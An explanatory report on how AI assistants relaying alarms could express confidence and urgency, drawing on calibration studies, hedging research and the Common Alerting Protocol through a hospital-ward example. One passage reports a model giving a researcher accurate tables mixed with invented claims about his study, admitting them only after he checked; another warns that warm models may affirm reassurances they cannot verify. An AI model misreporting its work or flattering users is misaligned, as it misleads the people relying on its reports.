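With advice that is right 80% of the time, people would make 6 more correct decisions. At 60% they would make 2 more, and at 50% the gains and losses would cancel out. With Dana's alarm, which is right about 2% of the time, they would make nearly 10 fewer. A manner that improves people's decisions in a laboratory with a fairly reliable aid could therefore worsen them on a ward, even if it affected people in the same way.

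This treats every mistake as equally bad, though some are worse than others. Accepting a warm "All quiet on the ward tonight" would nearly always be correct, but when it was wrong, a patient could die. If warmth makes operators more likely to accept any message, it may do the most harm in reassurances, where mistakes are rare and operators have the least reason to check.

These experiments provide the least evidence about cheerfulness. Guyton's encouraging feedback, with its praise and exclamation marks, comes closest, but it appeared after each decision and contained no warnings. The warm chatbot answered trivia questions. Neither experiment tested a cheerful message that contained bad news.

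People usually sound cheerful when things are going well, so an operator could take a cheerful manner as a sign that the problem is minor. "Hi Dana! Quick one for you, bed 12 has stopped breathing!" includes the important fact, but it sounds like a message about an empty drip. Dana might believe the alarm and still finish what she was doing before she went. Experiments that count only how often people accept an assistant's advice would record that as a success.

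## Whether a language model's stated confidence can be believed

A probability in a warning helps an operator only if it is roughly right. A hospital can base that probability on how many of its past alarms were true, but a language model can write "90% sure" or "probably" without any such count. Since people act on these phrases, it matters whether a model can estimate how likely it is to be right and whether its stated confidence matches that estimate.

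### Internal, stated and heard confidence

Suppose the assistant reads the data from bed 12 and writes that a loose sensor is causing the low oxygen reading. The model's internal confidence is how strongly it favours that explanation over others. Steyvers and colleagues estimated it from the probabilities a model gave to its possible answers. If a developer doesn't reveal these probabilities, researchers can ask the model the same question many times and count how many answers match the original. If 14 of 20 new answers also give a loose sensor as the cause, the internal confidence is about 70%.

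Stated confidence is how much confidence the message expresses, whether through a percentage, a hedge or a plain statement. Heard confidence is how sure Dana thinks the assistant is after reading the message.

A model's internal confidence, the confidence it states and the confidence a reader takes from its answer can all differ. The model's internal confidence might be 70%, but it might write "90%" and leave Dana thinking the matter is settled. Even if all three agreed, the explanation could still be wrong, because a model that gives the same wrong answer twenty times in a row has high internal confidence in that answer.

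### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose the assistant gives five alarms a 90% probability of being true, and three of them are. It gives another five a 50% probability, and one of them is true. Its stated probability is 30 percentage points too high in both groups, so its calibration error is 0.30.

The Brier score looks at each alarm separately:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

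The outcome is 1 for a true alarm and 0 for a false one, and a lower score is better. The three true alarms at 90% add 0.01 each, the two false ones at 90% add 0.81 each, and the five alarms at 50% add 0.25 each. The total is 2.90, and dividing by the ten alarms gives a score of 0.29.

| What the assistant says about the ten alarms | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for the first five, 50% for the rest | 0.30 | 0.29 |
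| 40% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 60% for the first five, 20% for the rest | 0 | 0.20 |

An assistant that gave every alarm a 40% chance of being true would have no calibration error, because four of the ten alarms are true. But Dana couldn't use its figures to choose between alarms. The Brier score is better for the assistant in the last row, which separates the alarms that are more likely to be true from the others.

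The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an alarm's real chance of being true is q and the assistant states p, its expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The assistant can't change the second part, so it does best by stating p = q.

When events are rare, an assistant can earn a good Brier score without helping anyone identify them. If 2% of breathing alarms are true and the assistant gives every alarm a 2% chance of being true, it scores about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0, but the operator still can't tell which alarms are real. A hospital should therefore compare an assistant's score with that of a constant guess.

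### Fifteen models on one test

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave an answer and the probability that it was right.

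Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

So the best models were about as good as one careful person at judging their own answers. But a hospital that chose a cheaper model from the same family could get far less reliable percentages. Small models that a hospital could run on its own computers have a similar problem. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), five small models stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on a hard test. Their stated confidence was also much worse calibrated than their internal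 probabilities on that test, but not consistently so on easier tests.

### One model on five tasks

Several studies from the second half of 2026 tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and their results differ greatly. The last row of the table is for a version called Sol Ultra.

| Task | Average stated confidence | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 98% | 97% | Sánchez |
| Telling real portraits from AI-generated ones | 93% | 93% | Kim and colleagues |
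| Matching short texts to their writers' ages | 64% | 63% | Lee |
| Finding facts in a folder of documents | 98% | 82% | Sánchez |
| Solving open problems in mathematics | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |

The charts and documents come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit of models doing a financial analyst's work. Models had to combine facts from several documents, sometimes with irrelevant files mixed in. Sol stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers, and the table shows the results for those answers. The grading software marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the real gap is probably somewhat smaller.

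Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98% on both the charts and the documents, but its answers were correct much less often on the documents. Its good calibration on the charts may therefore have been partly luck, since a model whose stated confidence is always 98% will look well calibrated on any task where it is right 98% of the time.

Sol's confidence was more informative in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Its average confidence was 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Some of the difference between the studies might be because a portrait shows the model all the evidence at once, whereas a model searching a folder may not know that it has missed a document. An assistant that sees a monitor's readings but not the patient is also missing evidence.

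In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The average confidence of one model, Sol, was almost exactly in line with its accuracy, but its confidence did not indicate which of its matches were correct, so the average alone can mislead. The test is narrow because it used only three texts.

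The mathematics result shows the opposite pattern. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had Sol Ultra list 100 open problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. It solved nine of the 87 that the researchers counted. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% every time. Yet it solved a larger share of the problems it rated at 75% or higher (4 of 17) than of the rest (5 of 70).

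Some of that overconfidence comes from how the researchers built the list. They included only problems that the model had predicted it would probably solve, so the list contains many where it had overestimated its chances. Inflated percentages can evidently still put tasks in a useful order. If an assistant's figures for alarms were like this, Dana could use them to decide which bed to visit first, but shouldn't use them to decide whether to go at all.

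Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 more often stated too little confidence than too much. Its stated confidence was 89% on the charts, where it got 97% right, and 67% in Lee's experiment, where it got 94% right. In the portrait study, its confidence was about six points too low. In the document search, its most confident answers were about as accurate as it stated when the folder held only relevant files, but about five points less accurate when the folder also held irrelevant ones. Stating too little confidence is safer than stating too much if it makes an operator check the warning, but it could also lead her to dismiss a correct one.

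Calibration can change quickly between generations of models. Most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested in June 2026 were overconfident about the portraits, by up to 29 points. Of the five newer models they tested about four weeks later, none was overconfident by more than about three points. Later models may be even better calibrated, on this task or on others. But good calibration on portraits or charts doesn't show how well a model will judge a hospital's alarms. The hospital would have to test the model on those alarms and determine which were true.

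### Whether hedges follow internal confidence

An assistant's confidence is easier to check when it is given as a number than as a word such as "probably". If an assistant gives a hundred warnings at 73% confidence, a hospital can count how many were correct and see whether the total is close to 73. The hospital can't check "probably" this way until someone decides what probability the word stands for.

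Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured how well the wording of 16 models matched their internal confidence. For each claim, they compared the internal confidence with a rating from 0 to 1 of how decisive the wording sounded:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If the assistant's internal confidence is 70% but it writes "The sensor is loose", which sounds fully decisive, it scores 0.7 for that claim. The researchers gave equal weight to each level of internal confidence, so a model that always sounded fully decisive would score about 0.5 overall.

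When the researchers asked their questions without further instructions, the models' scores averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. The models often used no hedges, even when their internal confidence was low. Asking them to express uncertainty, with the instruction that worked best for each model and set of questions, raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Telling the models to reflect on their own confidence helped more, improving some scores by up to 61%.

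A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way. If "perhaps" always went with 80% internal confidence, operators could learn that, even though people use the word differently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. Liu and Cohan calculated the model's average internal confidence when it used each hedge on one set, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence elsewhere.

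For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 11 points on new questions of the same kind and 26 points on other kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges were more stable, with errors of 8 and 12 points. But its internal confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used, so the researchers could learn little from the hedge.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across sets of questions. Much of this agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. An operator could reasonably take a hedge from such a model as a sign of some doubt, but shouldn't rely much on whether it wrote "likely" or "possibly".

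Some of the phrases a language model uses to express confidence would mislead anyone who took them at face value. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability behind phrases that GPT-4o used when answering science questions. "Almost certain" averaged 0.68, slightly below "I think" at 0.71.

A model can also give good confidence percentages while its wording shows no doubt. The 19 models in the portrait study wrote 3,738 short reasons for their answers, and essentially none expressed uncertainty or mentioned intuition. About half of the people who did the same task said they had relied on feeling or intuition. A hospital that showed nurses a model's explanation without its percentage could be leaving out the more informative part.

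*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), a study of seven languages, found that models' stated percentages were less well calibrated than their hedges on multiple-choice questions. Internal probabilities were better calibrated than either. The study converted each hedge to a range of probabilities based on how native speakers understood such phrases. The models favoured round percentages such as 25%, 50% and 75%. They had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

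For these models, a percentage would be less accurate than "probably", even though it would look more precise. Taken together, the methods were better calibrated in English than in most of the other languages, so a hospital that tested its assistant in English would need to test it again before using it in Japanese or Hindi.

### What a probability word means to the listener

A hedge that matched the model's internal confidence could still mislead a listener who understood it differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands words for probability. The average probability people assigned to "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and the average for "common" ranged from 34% to 71%.

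Official definitions of words like "common" and "rare" refer to much lower frequencies than the public assumes. European guidance on drug labels uses "common" for side effects affecting 1% to 10% of patients and "rare" for those affecting at most 0.1%. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, found that four chatbots read the words more as the public does. The chatbots' average figures for "common" ranged from about 17% to 66%. If an assistant wrote that false alarms were "common", a pharmacist who knew the guidance and a patient's family might have very different ideas of how often they happen.

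Newer models interpret probability words roughly as the public does. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a percentage to each of eleven expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave higher figures for all except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

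This could make a model's warnings sound too weak. If a model uses "possible" for a 51% chance and Dana takes it to mean 37%, she will underestimate the danger. But the experiment tested the words alone, and an assistant might use them differently in a message about a patient.

### Describing another system's risk estimate

If the monitor supplies a probability, an assistant relaying a warning doesn't have to judge the risk itself, only put the probability into words accurately. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this task. They gave each model 100 estimates from an imaginary prediction system, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and asked for two descriptions.

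One description gave the likelihood, with seven options from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The other gave how uncertain the estimate was. These differ because a hospital could estimate that 2% of its alarms are true from either 1 true alarm in 50 or 20 in 1,000, and the second estimate would be much less uncertain.

Models scored higher if they chose stronger words for higher numbers, and lost points if they left some of the words unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood and always chose the same words for the same numbers. Most of the other models were small, and none of them scored above 0.78.

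GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. The low scores are partly due to the scoring method, because GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates.

The researchers also gave the models the exact likelihood and a figure for how firm the estimate was, so that the models had nothing to calculate. The models' scores did not improve, which suggests that they have trouble choosing words rather than doing arithmetic.

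GPT-5.4's result suggests that a strong model can turn a monitor's probability into a sensible phrase. But the experiment's lowest likelihood was 5%, well above the 1.9% for Dana's breathing alarm. The models also had to choose from fixed lists, whereas an assistant writing freely could add a greeting, explanation or reassurance that changed how the phrase sounded.

### Severe risks and anxious users

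A model should describe the same level of risk in the same way whether it concerns a restaurant or a cancer. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested models on both, as well as on floods, allergic reactions, gambling and trips to see the northern lights. Context affected how well some models' words matched the numbers, but their scores were not consistently better or worse when the stakes were high.

They cite an earlier study in which Jackson and colleagues wrote questions as patients might and asked chatbots what words such as "rare" meant. The chatbots often gave no number, and the odds of this were about 3.3 times as high when the condition was severe and about 4.6 times as high when the wording was anxious. Answers to anxious questions were also 69% longer. When the researchers required a number, severity or anxiety significantly changed it in 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word.

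These results don't necessarily conflict. The chatbots date from March 2025 and could answer freely in the first experiment. The later study made models pick a phrase and mainly scored whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers. A model could score well on that measure and still describe every cancer risk in milder words than an equally likely risk in a restaurant.

More recent models still respond to a user's worries. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared how three models advised imaginary patients with a bulging blood vessel in the brain, some of whom feared that it would burst and some of whom feared the treatment. GPT-5.4 used fewer hedges with those who feared a burst (1.03 per hundred words instead of 1.35). Gemini 3 Pro began with its recommendation in 4.5% of its answers to patients who feared a burst, compared with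 30% for those who feared treatment.

These were conversations with patients, and a nurse would ask different questions. But if Dana wrote "Please tell me he's not crashing", a model that responded in the same way might begin with sympathy and give the probability later or not at all. An assistant that writes its first message from the monitor's data alone would avoid this problem until somebody replied.

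### Confidence in the alarm and confidence in the summary

When an assistant reports an alarm for bed 12, it can be confident that its message matches the monitor's data without being confident that the patient is in danger.

Suppose the assistant relays 1,000 breathing alarms and misreports ten of them, perhaps by naming the wrong bed. It could honestly say that it was 99% confident in each message. If only 1.9% of the monitor's alarms are true, about 19 of the 1,000 would concern a patient in danger. A nurse who read "99% confident" would probably take that as the chance that the patient was in danger.

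Measuring the model's internal confidence would not reveal this mistake. If researchers gave the assistant the same alarm data twenty times, it would probably report an alarm in bed 12 every time, and its internal confidence would be 100%. That agreement would show only that the model reads the data consistently. The assistant needs other evidence to estimate the chance that the alarm is true, such as the hospital's record of past alarms or a second sensor.

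The calibration results for models' own answers apply most directly when the assistant adds a judgement, such as that the cause is "probably a loose sensor". When it only repeats the monitor's probability, it matters more whether it copies or describes the figure correctly. A single message can do both, and the reader may not notice which parts are data and which are the model's opinion.

Sánchez describes a case of this from his own work. While he was preparing his audit, Claude Fable 5 gave him tables that matched his result files and three unsupported claims about how the study worked, with no obvious change of tone between the two. He grew suspicious because the model's account of the study was inconsistent, and it admitted the errors after he had checked the documents. This single incident can't show how often such mixtures occur. He recommends linking each statement to evidence that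 others can check, because a confidence score for the whole answer doesn't show which parts the model made up. A message about bed 12 could likewise give the correct oxygen reading and an invented reason for it, and nothing in the wording would show Dana which part came from the monitor.

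## How a language model could phrase a warning it passes on

Suppose the hospital adds a monitor that checks for internal bleeding after surgery, and 29% of its alerts are correct. It sends an alert for the patient in bed 7. If he is bleeding, he could die within the hour. Dana can usually find out whether he is bleeding by taking his blood pressure and looking at his wound drain, which takes about two minutes.

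The losses from the earlier example were 1 unit for looking, 20 for calling the response team and 100 for leaving a patient in danger. The average loss would be 0.29 × 100 = 29 units if Dana ignored the alert, 20 if she called the team at once, and 1 + 0.29 × 20 = 6.8 if she looked first. A good message should therefore prompt Dana to check the patient in bed 7 soon, before she decides whether to call the team.

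### One alert written five ways

| Manner | Message |
|---|---|
| Cheerful | "Hi Dana! Just a quick one: the surgical monitor has flagged internal bleeding in bed 7. You're a star!" |
| Flat | "Internal bleeding alert, bed 7." |
| Urgent | "DANGER! Bed 7 is bleeding internally. Go NOW!" |
| Heavily hedged | "I'm not certain, but there may be signs that could possibly suggest some bleeding in bed 7. It might be worth a look." |
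| Full | "Bed 7: check blood pressure and wound drain within 10 minutes. Surgical monitor alert for internal bleeding: life-threatening, true about 3 times in 10." |

None of the experiments described so far compared messages like these on a ward, so the claims below are predictions from research on alarms, recorded voices and chat assistants.

The effect of the cheerful message is the hardest to predict. The warmth might lead Dana to believe the alert and call the team without looking, or "just a quick one" might lead her to finish her medication round first.

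Dana's response to the flat message would depend mostly on what she had learned about the monitor. In Wiczorek and Manzey's simulated plant, people usually checked amber warnings that were also true 29% of the time, but checking took only a click. Dana has to walk to the bed, so she would probably check less often. A new nurse who didn't know the monitor's record might take the message as certain, since people accepted an AI's plain statements about as often as statements that expressed certainty.

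The urgent message would probably make Dana respond slightly sooner, at least for the first few nights. But it states as fact something that is false 71 times in 100. If she believed it and called the team every time, 100 alerts would cost 2,000 units, compared with 680 if she looked first. After a few weeks she would probably learn to discount "DANGER", and the hospital would have no stronger word left for alarms that are nearly always true.

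The hedged message would be unlikely to make Dana call the team too soon, because first-person hedges made people accept fewer wrong answers. She would be more likely to put off checking the patient. If she skipped one in five of these alerts at random, about 6 of the 29 bleeding patients in every 100 alerts would go unchecked. The message also leaves out how dangerous the bleeding would be, much as the first officer of Avianca flight 52 left out the danger when he asked for "priority". And the hedges don't show whether the chance of bleeding is 29% or 5%.

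The full message is the best choice on present evidence. It tells Dana to go to the bed but makes clear that the alert is probably false. The instruction comes first in case she reads only one line. On a busy night, she could still read "3 times in 10" as "probably nothing", even with the severity beside it. The hospital's doctors would need to set the ten-minute limit. If the hospital has no count of past true alerts, the model should leave the probability out instead of guessing.

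### The Common Alerting Protocol

Emergency services already have a standard format that keeps these facts separate. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from the standards body OASIS, sets out how to write a public alert that many warning systems can use. An official issues one message, and each system converts it into its own form, such as television captions, a synthesised voice on the telephone or a siren. The format grew out of work by more than 130 emergency managers and technical experts who first met in 2001.

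Every description of an event must include values for severity, urgency (here, the time available to act) and certainty (confidence in the observation or prediction).

| Urgency | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: act at once | Extreme: extraordinary threat to life or property | Observed: has happened or is happening |
| Expected: act within the next hour | Severe: significant threat | Likely: above about 50% |
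| Future: act in the near future | Moderate: possible threat | Possible: about 50% or less |
| Past: no longer any need to act | Minor: minimal or no known threat | Unlikely: close to 0% |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The alert for bed 7 would be "Immediate", "Severe" and "Possible". If the patient in bed 11 came out in a rash after a new drug, that alert might be "Expected", "Moderate" and "Observed". A model that had to choose one tone for each alert might sound fairly concerned about both, because the danger to bed 7 is severe but uncertain, while the danger to bed 11 is certain but less severe. Dana couldn't tell from the tone that bed 7 needs a check right away, while bed 11 needs treatment within the hour and no check.

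The three fields allow 64 combinations, not counting "Unknown". Nobody could reliably tell 64 tones of voice apart, so a model that relies on tone has to discard most of this information.

The format has its own weaknesses. "Possible" covers almost everything up to 50%, so the bleeding alert at 29% and the breathing alarm at 1.9% would get the same word. A hospital could avoid this by putting the 29% figure in the format's optional field for extra data. Sources also disagree about a chance of exactly 50%. *CAP Alert Elements*, a training sheet from the World Meteorological Organization, counts it as "Likely", while OASIS counts it as "Possible". The definition of "Moderate" severity as a "possible threat" also brings probability back into a field that should be about harm.

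It would also help to fill in other optional fields, such as the device that raised the alert, the time the alert expires and the recommended type of response. One response type, "Assess", means that the recipient should evaluate the information. OASIS advises against using it in public warnings, but it is close to what Dana should do.

Each message must also be marked as real, an exercise or a test. A label might have helped the officers who saw a simulated attack on their screens in 1979. It would not have prevented the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, because the employee sent it as a real alert.

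Even if a warning stores urgency, severity and probability in separate fields, a language model that puts the warning into words can blend them into one tone. A hospital could prevent this by having ordinary software copy each field into a fixed place in the message. The model would then write only the parts whose wording varies, such as a summary of the patient's operation.

### What developers ask of their models

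A hospital's instructions add to the behaviour the developer trained into the model. OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec, which has moved away from prescribing a style. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced a version from early 2025, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the current version, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around the underlying values of faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

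Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. Preference is a poor guide to phrasing warnings, though it is sensible for casual chat. Most of the anaesthesia staff in Zurich preferred the softer alarm sounds, yet they made twice as many mistakes about medium-priority alarms with them. A hospital would do better to keep one style for its alerts than to let the model adapt the style to each nurse.

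The guidance on honesty is more useful here. The model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. An earlier version, published in October 2025, listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the current version also asks the model not to tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

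These principles would rule out the urgent message for bed 7, which states a doubtful alert as a fact. They don't clearly favour the full message over the hedged one, since both express uncertainty.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to alarms, although none of the five values is specifically about them. Under this passage, a model should raise consequences that a person may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. The example is somebody about to send an angry email. On a ward, the passage would mean that an assistant shouldn't hold back an alert because it expects Dana to dismiss it.

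Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Relaying an alarm that is probably false but concerns a danger that could kill is one such case. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A hospital that wants a particular kind of warning should write its own instructions and check that the model follows them.

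Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI emphasises rules. Good character might help a model handle an alarm that nobody had planned for. But operators learn how much to trust a warning more easily when its wording stays the same, so a hospital would probably still want fixed rules for routine alerts.

Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. That principle supports leaving the decision about bed 7 to Dana, but it doesn't determine how the alert should sound.

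### A chatbot and a dashboard in a factory

Industrial managers also make decisions from machine data and alarms, and some can now ask a chatbot about them. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, tested whether this helps. They gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a dashboard of charts and filters. Both drew on the same simulated machine readings, alarms and maintenance records. The managers did three increasingly difficult tasks, the easiest of which was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

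| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Seconds, chatbot | Seconds, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 | 118 |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 | 181 |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 | 339 |

Managers with the chatbot were clearly faster on the easiest task, but the time differences on the other two could be due to chance. Across all three tasks, accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Managers with the chatbot found the work less demanding, although this advantage shrank as the tasks became harder. On the hardest task, they scored slightly lower than the dashboard group but still rated the work as easier. A nurse's report that an assistant makes her job feel easier is therefore weak evidence that it improves her decisions.

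The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to act on the chatbot's information if they could first verify it with another tool.

Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may partly explain why the dashboard group caught up. Figliè and colleagues think the main reason is that a dashboard keeps many facts in view at once, whereas a chatbot gives one reply at a time. They recommend combining the two. For Dana, that could mean a short message about bed 7 with a link to his readings, and a screen that lists every active alarm when there are several.

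The experiment doesn't show how people respond to a relayed alarm, because the managers asked the chatbot questions when they were ready, whereas an alert interrupts Dana. The experiment also didn't vary the chatbot's tone.

### Four hard cases

Sometimes a model has reason to doubt the alarm it must relay. Suppose bed 7's chart shows that his blood pressure was normal a few minutes ago. Also suppose that half of patients in the early stages of bleeding still have normal pressure, as do 95% of patients with false alerts. The chance that he is bleeding is then

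0.29 × 0.5 ÷ (0.29 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.95) ≈ 18%

More doubt is justified, but Dana should still look, because looking is the best choice at any probability between 1.25% and 95%. The assistant should send the usual alert and add the evidence so that she can weigh it herself: "Blood pressure was normal at 02:10." Saying "I think this is a false alarm" would give her the conclusion without the reason, and might persuade her not to look.

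The model should also say where its evidence comes from. OASIS describes a community in which one message activates every warning system, and expects people to be more likely to act because several channels corroborate the alert. But if the message is wrong, every channel repeats the error. Similarly, an alarm tone, a red light and an assistant's text about bed 7 could all come from one loose sensor, in which case the three together are no more reliable than any one of them.

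Repeated false alarms need a different response. Suppose the bleeding alert for bed 7 has gone off nine times tonight, falsely each time. If each alert independently had a 29% chance of being true, nine false ones in a row would happen less than 5% of the time (0.71⁹ ≈ 0.046). A fault that affects every alert, such as a badly placed sensor, is a likelier explanation, so the 29% average for all patients no longer fits this one.

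Suppose a nurse has checked a patient after each of nine bleeding alerts in one night and found no bleeding. For the tenth, the assistant could write: "Bleeding alert, bed 7, tenth tonight. You checked after each of the first nine and found no bleeding, most recently at 03:40. Please check the patient and replace the sensor." Replacing the sensor would do more good than any change of wording, and the assistant shouldn't use more forceful words to win back the nurse's attention. It also shouldn't stop sending the alerts on its own authority, because a patient with a faulty sensor can still start to bleed.

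In the public alert format, an "Update" replaces an earlier message and a "Cancel" withdraws it, and both identify the message they refer to. In one of the scenarios OASIS used to design the format, officials discover that an alert was wrong and cancel it. Telephone systems stop making calls, broadcasters send out the cancellation and road signs return to normal. If Dana found that the patient in bed 7 was fine, the assistant could likewise withdraw the alert from everyone who had received it, so that a second nurse didn't come running.

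If the operator is panicking, the full message may be too long. Suppose Dana reaches bed 7 and writes, "he's grey and I can't wake him, what do I do". The 29% no longer matters, because she now has much stronger evidence than the alert. She needs one instruction, such as "Press the emergency button now", and the next step once she has done it.

A model might not do this by default. In research by Jackson and colleagues, chatbots gave longer answers to anxious questions and more often left out numbers. Sympathy would also delay the instruction. The hospital's doctors could write the steps in advance, so that the model only had to choose the right list and send it one line at a time. The public format also has a response type for this, "Execute", which directs people to carry out an existing plan. It is uncertain how well such messages work on someone who is panicking, since most of the evidence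 comes from calm people at computers.

Finally, Dana might ask at the end of her shift, "Everyone's OK, right?" A friendly "Yes, all quiet!" would usually be true, but less often than it seems. Suppose 1 surgical patient in 100 bleeds during a shift, the monitor catches 80% of them, and each patient sets off at most one alert. With 29% of alerts true, a patient whose monitor stays silent has about a 0.2% chance of having a bleed that it missed. If a ward has 30 such patients, the chance that at least one of them has a missed bleed is

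1 − 0.998³⁰ ≈ 6%

So an assistant that said everyone was fine would be wrong about one time in 17, even though each silent monitor was right 99.8% of the time. The question also prompts the model to confirm something it can't verify, and a model trained to be warm may be especially likely to do so.

An honest answer would report only what the monitors have recorded: "There have been no bleeding alerts since 04:15. Bed 9's sensor has been disconnected since 05:30, so nothing is monitoring him." The public format similarly distinguishes "Cancel", which withdraws an earlier message, from "AllClear", which means that the danger has passed. A lack of alerts justifies neither, and someone has to look at the patients before the assistant can report that they are well.
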